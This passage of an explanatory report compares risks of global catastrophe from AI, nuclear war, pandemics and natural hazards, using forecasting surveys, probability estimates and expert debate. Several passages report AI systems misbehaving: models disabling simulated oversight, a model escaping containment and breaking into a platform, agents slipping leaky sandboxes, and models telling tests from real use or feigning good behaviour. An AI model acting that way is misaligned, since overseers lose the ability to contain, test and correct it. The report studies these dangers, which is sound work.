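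Other transitions weaken the case for delay. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen man-made dangers add up to about 8% a century, which McAleese compares with Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, 8% a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than one point. But the danger may rise suddenly when a new technology arrives. A safe superintelligence built beforehand might protect people from it, though hurrying to build one would leave less time to make it safe.

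The calculation is a useful illustration of method, but its conclusion depends mostly on the guess that research removes one point of risk a year. If the true figure were 0.05 points, delay would increase total risk once the other transitions were included. McAleese also assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers and that delay wouldn't create new ones. He doubts the second assumption because cheaper computing hardware could let more groups, including careless ones, build a superintelligence later.

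Ord's figures also count only existential catastrophes. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) cites an analysis that estimates the annual chance of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1%. Most such wars would not be existential, but at 1%, the chance of nuclear war during a year's delay would be as large as the reduction in the chance of AI catastrophe from that delay. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore accept all of McAleese's guesses and still be much less keen on delay.

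AI is also partly a state risk. As long as models that could help someone make a pathogen are available, each year brings another chance of misuse.

### Technologies that could save or ruin us

AI might do a great deal of good, and delaying it would delay those benefits. Baum uses "great downside dilemma" for a choice in which success would greatly improve human life and failure could end civilisation. American physicists faced one in 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb. Some feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was very unlikely and went ahead with the test, although they called for further work on the subject in their report.

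Cooling the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere poses a similar choice. It could prevent much of the harm from climate change. But the particles last only five to ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped the supply, temperatures would rise quickly while people were still dealing with that disaster.

Baum applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what this report calls advanced AI. If AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from other causes without it, launching it would look safer. Desperate people have more reason to take risks, so Baum suggests that reducing poverty and greenhouse gas emissions would also make a reckless launch less tempting.

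In another of Baum's examples, AGI has a 51% chance of doubling the population, with no loss in quality of life, and a 49% chance of killing everyone, so the expected population rises by 2%. He leaves open whether humanity should accept the gamble. Many people would refuse, which suggests they don't judge such gambles by expected population.

In practice, a few companies and governments make this choice for the rest of humanity. The choice is also not all or nothing, since AI built for one purpose, such as medical research, might bring some of the benefits with less of the danger. Baum argues, in effect, that narrow AI and AGI are hard to separate, because progress in narrow AI may help people build AGI. He warned that giving up AGI might also mean giving up much of ordinary computing, since AGI needs only a sufficiently powerful computer and no exotic materials.

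That was a fair description in 2014, but training the leading models now takes very large data centres. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that this kind of requirement could slow the spread of military AI. It does less to stop a finished model from spreading, because anyone can copy the model once its developer has published it.

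### How AI changes nuclear risk

AI has its own column in the table, but it also affects the risks in the other columns. Researchers call something a risk factor if it makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could already be a risk factor. For instance, a race between the United States and China to lead in AI might make war more likely and cooperation on every other danger harder. They describe such causal paths but do not estimate how much risk each adds. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits, so their argument cannot show whether AI raises or lowers risk overall.

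The danger from AI overlaps most clearly with that from nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues asked whether military AI could kill at least a million people across several regions. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to do so in the near term, given their cost and the number that factories could produce. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons.

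AI could undermine nuclear deterrence even if it had no role in launching weapons. Countries hide some of their weapons so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a first strike. Liu and colleagues warn that AI-enhanced surveillance could reveal the hidden weapons. A government that expected to lose its missiles would have more reason to fire them early in a crisis.

AI could also affect the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could speed up escalation, reinforce leaders' blind spots and flood them with information when they have only minutes to think.

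AI might also help officers recognise a false alarm of a nuclear attack sooner. Early-warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that AI could improve how they process, check and present information. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

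The balance depends on how people respond to the software's warnings. If AI halved the number of false alarms, but officers came to trust it and were three times as likely to believe each one, the chance of a mistaken launch would rise by half even though the software had improved.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, governments are adding AI to nuclear weapons systems before they have the safeguards to manage it. Other protections are also weakening. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Yet Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that concern about AI has led to some international cooperation, which has already modestly reduced nuclear risks.

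### How AI changes biological risk

AI can also both increase and reduce biological risks. A model that is good at virology can help a medical researcher or a terrorist. AI surveillance might help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, though Liu and colleagues note that it would also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents.

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped Massachusetts laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. All participants could search the internet, and 77 of them, chosen at random, could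 also use the leading models of mid-2025 with some safety filters switched off.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

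The people with AI did get further. More of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of those without AI. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, since they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they were beginners, and an experienced biologist might get more out of the same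 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models are now more than a year old.

Company assessments of newer models are more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapon. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. These judgements are consistent with the trial. It measured what beginners achieved with older models, while a company choosing its safeguards has to consider what a newer model might let a more skilled person do.

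## How likely is each catastrophe?

Scientists can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions by counting past ones, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count, so almost every estimate for AI comes from asking people what they expect. Their answers range from almost zero to more than 50%, partly because they disagree and partly because researchers have asked them different questions.

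### Forecasts from 2026

Some of the most detailed figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute ran this wave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. An earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), received answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank staff.

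In Wave 9 a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the institute's 2022 tournament. Experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers without a scenario. These are the median figures for a catastrophe from AI:

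| By the end of | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% with rapid AI progress and 10% when no scenario was specified. The institute calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

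These answers suggest that experts see the danger from AI as mostly additional to the others. Subtracting AI's risk from the total leaves about 5% for everything else, both with rapid progress (15 − 10) and when no scenario is specified (10 − 5). With slow progress, AI's 2% is 30% of a total of roughly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These subtractions are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another.

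In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Choosing between the columns requires a view on how likely rapid progress is. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, argues that an earlier LEAP report wrongly presented one figure as the experts' probability of rapid progress. Forecasters had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. A forecaster who answered 30% might have been almost certain that progress would not be rapid, but expected 30% of the panel to disagree.

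The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, with a 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. These figures are about twice the experts' or more. The forecasts also differed between models, with Claude Opus 5 at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. In July, one model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but a benchmark can only score forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

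Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, prompted 241 models from 33 developers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, without setting a time limit. The median estimate was 10%, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models tended to produce higher estimates.

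This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk considers the answers unlikely to be independent judgements. Treating them as 241 extra opinions would count the same human opinions many times.

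### Why the MIT study's figures are so much higher

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave far higher figures for a much shorter period. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the concentration of power and 16.6% from competition between developers. They put 18 of the study's 24 risks at 10% or more. These figures assume that companies and governments take no new precautions. With cost-effective precautions, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12%, but none fell below 5%. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 at only 0.3%.

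The difference in thresholds probably explains most of the gap. LEAP's threshold is about 800 times the Delphi study's million deaths, and some harms could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study without any deaths. The five-year horizon narrows the gap, since less can go wrong by 2030 than by 2100.

Another question in Wave 9 helps to separate these effects. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by that year (62% × 25%). So LEAP's experts also gave double-digit figures for a smaller harm.

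The difference in thresholds cannot fully explain the gap, however. The 16% covers every kind of AI accident or attack, with a threshold of only 50 deaths, yet Saeri and colleagues got a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million. One reason may be that each expert rated only risks within their own specialism, and people may choose a specialism because it worries them. Another is that the study reports means, while LEAP reports medians, and a few very high estimates can raise a mean considerably. For example, when 1,321 AI researchers answered the question that Kauk later put to the models, their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

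### Ord's table and the 2022 tournament

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the best-known earlier attempt to put all the dangers on one scale. McAleese quoted his figures for AI, nuclear war and climate change. Ord also put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanic eruptions and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. He put the total risk at about 1 in 6. These were one philosopher's considered judgements, and Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

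The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, rather than relying on a single judgement. Participants tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gave participants a reason to think carefully, but it may also have encouraged them to keep their forecasts close to the group's.

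The table shows the tournament's median forecasts for 2100 beside Ord's figures. The experts are AI specialists in the AI row and nuclear specialists in the nuclear row.

| Danger | Existential catastrophe (Ord) | 10% of humanity dead: experts | 10% of humanity dead: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
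| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Any cause | About 17% | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Superforecasters in a forecasting tournament thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI may have ranked first for extinction because it could deliberately hunt for survivors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33% and notes that most of the tournament's estimates were low.

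The tournament included questions about climate change, but none about how likely it was to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Climate specialists had told the researchers that its effects would be too slow to fall within the five-year limit, and that extinction from it was extremely unlikely.

The specialists' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction from AI was almost eight times as high. Months of argument did not close the gap. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* is a long interview about these results with the economist who led the project.

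In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, compared with 20% for the worried group.

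Neither group moved far towards the other. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as a test showing that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

The two groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics, then, expected dangerous changes from advanced AI, but thought they would come later or stop short of an existential catastrophe this century. New evidence about AI in the next few years might settle how quickly these changes will come, but most of the rest of the disagreement would remain.

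### Were the better forecasters more worried?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. Individual specialists and superforecasters, however, were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

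Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four measures, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Specialists had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

Specialists' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are right about the danger. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Specialists predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Specialists may expect more change in their own fields, which was correct for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

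The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurately people forecast the near future and how worried they were about long-term risk. This removes one argument for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, their better record, but it doesn't support the high figures either. The institute will be able to check more questions in 2030, but those will still be about much smaller events than the death of a tenth of humanity.

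Forecasters who underestimated AI once may do so again, which is a reason to give LEAP's rapid scenario more weight than its panel's expectations suggest.

### How researchers estimate each danger

The US government's own assessment gives few such numbers. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned it from the research organisation RAND to meet the requirements of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six dangers and rates the evidence for each. The table gives its findings on likelihood.

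| Danger | Main evidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Traces of past impacts and observation of the sky | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Geological deposits | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Global warming above 4°C | Climate observations and models | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Expert judgement and studies of how a war might start | From negligible to more than 80% |
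| Pandemic | Past outbreaks for natural ones, very little for engineered ones | Natural pandemics becoming more common |
| AI catastrophe | Very little data or rigorous modelling | "Deeply uncertain" |

Geologists estimate the rate of supereruptions by counting their deposits. A supereruption leaves at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about a quarter of the volume of the Grand Canyon. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the most recent at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. Erosion and burial have destroyed or hidden the traces of others, so the true rate may be higher.

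These records give a rate per year, while the surveys of experts usually ask about a century. If the chance in any one year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in a hundred years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

The part in brackets is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power of 100 gives the chance for all hundred years. For supereruptions, Willis and colleagues put p at 0.000067, so P is about 0.67%. When p is this small, multiplying it by 100 gives almost the same answer. For a 3-kilometre asteroid, the chance over a century is about 0.001%.

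For larger annual risks, multiplying the annual chance by 100 overstates the risk over a century. The analysis of nuclear war that Baum cited in 2014 put the annual chance between 0.1% and 1%, which is between 9.5% and 63% over a century, rather than the 10% to 100% that multiplying gives. An 80% chance over a century corresponds to about 1.6% a year. These conversions also assume that the annual chance stays the same, which is reasonable for asteroids but doubtful for nuclear war, because a new treaty or crisis can change the risk within months.

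The risk from supereruptions depends on how often they occur and on what fraction would end civilisation, since most would not. If Ord's 1 in 10,000 is right and supereruptions occur at RAND's rate, only about one in 67 would be an existential catastrophe. With no modern example to study, researchers have to estimate that fraction from climate models and what they know about food supplies, so even the figures for natural dangers rest partly on judgement.

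The chance of nuclear war is harder to estimate because there has been none since the bombing of Japan in 1945. This record does rule out very high rates. If the chance were 5% a year, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of going the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war. At 1% a year, it would have had a 44% chance, and at 0.1% a year, a 92% chance. The record is therefore reasonably consistent with both of the lower rates, although one is ten times the other.

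Researchers therefore also use near misses, such as the one in October 1962, to estimate the chance of nuclear war. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses in 80 years, each with a 5% chance of leading to war. The annual chance would be 10 ÷ 80 × 0.05, or about 0.6%, which is roughly 47% over a century. The number of incidents comes from the historical record, but the 5% is a guess about what people would have done. Another method divides the path to war into steps, such as a false alarm, officers' belief in it and a leader's decision to fire, and multiplies their probabilities. This shows which step matters most, but there is still no record from which to estimate the later steps.

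Near misses are less useful for estimating AI risk, because researchers don't know how a failure in a weak system relates to one in a superintelligence. Willis and colleagues doubted that even structured surveys of experts would help much with such a new danger, and said they would have low confidence in a probability estimate from any source. They also argued that ranking such different dangers by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they described how each catastrophe might unfold and what could interrupt it. They added that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the probability is low.

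This approach suits an agency looking for ways to intervene, but is less useful to a government that must divide a fixed budget between asteroid defence and AI safety. Any division implies a view of how likely the two catastrophes are, and a written estimate at least lets others criticise that view.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) spread the figure widely. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a number sounds scientific but is not based on data. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treats the "probability of doom" as a number that people make up when the real question becomes too complicated.

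Nobody has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe. Hubinger's figure of 10% reflects how worried a well-informed person is, but it gives readers no way to check whether 10% is better than 3% or 30%. Experts also disagree, and the middle 90% of the 1,321 AI researchers gave answers from 0% to 70%.

The wording of a question can affect the answer even more than who is asked. When the tournament's researchers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one version of the question. With another it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The second version asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples of probabilities. Specialists and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities, but wording probably affects their answers too.

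Errors of this kind affect some comparisons less than others. LEAP's experts gave a figure of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. The same people gave both answers in the same format, so if they tend to give numbers that are too high, both figures will be too high but the fivefold ratio may still be about right. Their view that speed matters is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

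Very large differences between dangers are also informative. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is among the more sceptical estimates, yet it is almost 400 times the chance that a 3-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in a century. Even if the AI estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk from AI would still be larger. The estimates for AI and nuclear war are much closer together, and their order changes with the threshold and the group surveyed, so the surveys are not enough to rank those two.

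### Do worried people answer more often?

People who fear AI may be more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. People attending an event at Harvard answered a version of a question that AI researchers had been asked in 2023. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. Two years of progress in AI and a small change in wording may explain part of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject.

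Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. They recruited partly through an open form where experts could nominate themselves, and 163 of the 826 people they invited by other routes finished the survey. They also say that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The tournament's AI figures came from only about 30 specialists, so a few unusually worried or unworried people could have moved the median.

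One way to test for self-selection is to compare a narrow panel with a broad one. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff. When asked without a scenario, they gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's AI specialists had given 12% four years earlier. AI advanced faster than expected in between, which should have raised the estimate. The lower figure is what one would expect if the earlier group was unusually worried, although LEAP also worded its question slightly differently.

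How forecasters are selected can also lower their estimates. Superforecasters earn the title by predicting ordinary political and economic events over a year or two, where assuming that little will change usually works well. That habit may have contributed to their poor results on AI progress, and it could lead them to underestimate an unprecedented danger. Their figures are a useful check on the specialists', but not a neutral standard.

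### Does anyone count the same catastrophe twice?

If terrorists used AI to design a virus, an AI specialist might count the deaths under AI and a biologist might count them under engineered pandemics. Adding the two estimates would then count one catastrophe twice. In the tournament, the AI specialists' 12% and the nuclear specialists' 8% already add up to the 20% that experts gave for all causes, which leaves nothing for pandemics. This is partly because the figures are medians from different groups, but overlap between the categories may also contribute.

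The Delphi study's results can be misread in the same way. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because they never asked about the combined probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were different names for the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues also note that an AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

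LEAP avoids part of the problem by asking for the total directly, but its experts still disagreed about what to attribute to AI. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought nuclear war and pandemics remained substantial dangers on their own. Two experts could therefore expect the same events but attribute different shares of the risk to AI.

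For setting priorities, it would be more useful to estimate how much the total risk would fall if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 15%, and AI plays a part in two-thirds of that, or 10 percentage points. Suppose also that 3 of those points come from pandemics that terrorists would have started even without AI. Making AI perfectly safe would then lower the total by 7 points, and reducing the other 3 would require better control of laboratories and pathogens.

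## Does AI belong on the same list as nuclear war and pandemics?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Some other signatories had worked on the older dangers, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The center pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, was Meta's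 chief AI scientist at the time.

The signatories agreed to less than people often suppose. The sentence they signed contains no probability, date, route to extinction or proposed law. Two dangers can both deserve priority even if one is much more likely than the other. The press release's headline went further and described the risk of extinction from AI as on the scale of nuclear war. The sentence also lists the worst possible outcome of AI alongside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, most of which humanity would survive. But anyone who signed it accepted that extinction from AI is likely enough to need governments' attention, and that people can reduce the risk.

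### The case for listing AI

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so even a small chance of it may deserve attention. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Price therefore thinks people who dismiss the danger from AI need much stronger evidence than people who ask for precautions.

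Price illustrates the point with the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. For AI, he suggests a stricter standard from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. This figure is hard to apply because it is unclear whether a flight corresponds to one AI model, one year or one century.

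Under this principle, AI belongs on the list even without an exact figure. Governments pay astronomers to look for large asteroids, and even sceptical forecasters think AI is more likely than an asteroid to cause a catastrophe this century. But asteroid surveys are cheap, and nobody gives up anything valuable to carry them out. The same reasoning supports safety research and monitoring of AI more strongly than a long delay in developing it, which might mean giving up a great deal.

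One objection is that anyone could block any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that the problem doesn't arise with AI because experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on how much those experts know. They understand the technology, but no one has experience of human extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubts that AI company staff know much about how the world works outside their own field.

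Some of the experts have also become less worried. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because his research pointed to a technical solution. But in September, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic confirmed that they believe this. Their statements are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

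Current systems provide some evidence too. In experiments designed to elicit misbehavior, models have disabled simulated oversight. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped containment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident mentioned in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. Containment can therefore fail even with systems far weaker than a superintelligence, though a break-in is very far from a global catastrophe.

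### Does AI have a way to kill everyone?

Scientists know how a bomb or a virus kills, and they have seen both do it. LeCun thinks nothing comparable exists for AI. Forlini interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) after several incidents in which AI agents got out of control. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked, and the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he calls every estimate of the danger a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

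LeCun went further in Seoul in October 2026, calling an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (Park, 2026). He said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers could not appear suddenly. He added that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire for power. In his view, evolution gave humans both, but engineers have no reason to build a desire for power into a machine. His essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

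Marcus, a cognitive scientist, considers many AI risks real and expects superintelligence eventually, but he objects that no one has convincingly explained how even a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. Benthall (2026) complains in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard that might end humanity.

Pinker and Bostrom both separate intelligence from goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. But in his paperclip scenario, the machine resists people even though it has no desire for power. Pinker is more confident than Bostrom that engineers would notice and correct this in time.

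LeCun may be right that better design would have prevented the incidents, but people could also have prevented Chernobyl. Jets became safe partly because investigators learned from decades of crashes, none of which threatened humanity as a whole. LeCun's claim about gradual progress is also open to doubt. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. The software exception is important because AI systems are themselves software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and suggests that this may be the start of a self-reinforcing cycle.

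Marcus's objection is harder to answer. People who fear extinction often reply that nobody can predict a superintelligence's plan, just as a beginner can't predict how a chess champion will win. This is a reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't show that a winning plan exists. The objection applies mainly to extinction, though. An AI system, or a terrorist using one, could kill a tenth of humanity with an engineered virus, and how viruses kill is well understood. So the lack of a convincing route to extinction weakens the case for the 2023 statement's wording more than the case for counting AI among global catastrophic risks.

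### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. A new ability changes the economy only after companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

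Some researchers call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined by its course, and more observations resolved the question. Nuclear war is different because the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet, so more observation would remove little of it.

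Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary testing would catch a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard systems that only pretend to behave well as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect such deception.

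This argument is strongest for systems that fail openly and weaker for systems that can tell a test from real use, as some models already can. The asteroid comparison also doesn't show that AI should be left off the list. Astronomers studied YR4 closely because they did not know whether it would hit, and an AI risk that might be zero could justify research for the same reason. But AI researchers have no equivalent of a telescope, and they don't agree on what observation would prove that a future superintelligence was safe.

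Narayanan and Kapoor's critics dispute both the slow pace they predict and their category of speculative risk. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects rapid progress, argues against six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning its goals. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035, but calls biological attack the most concrete catastrophic danger.

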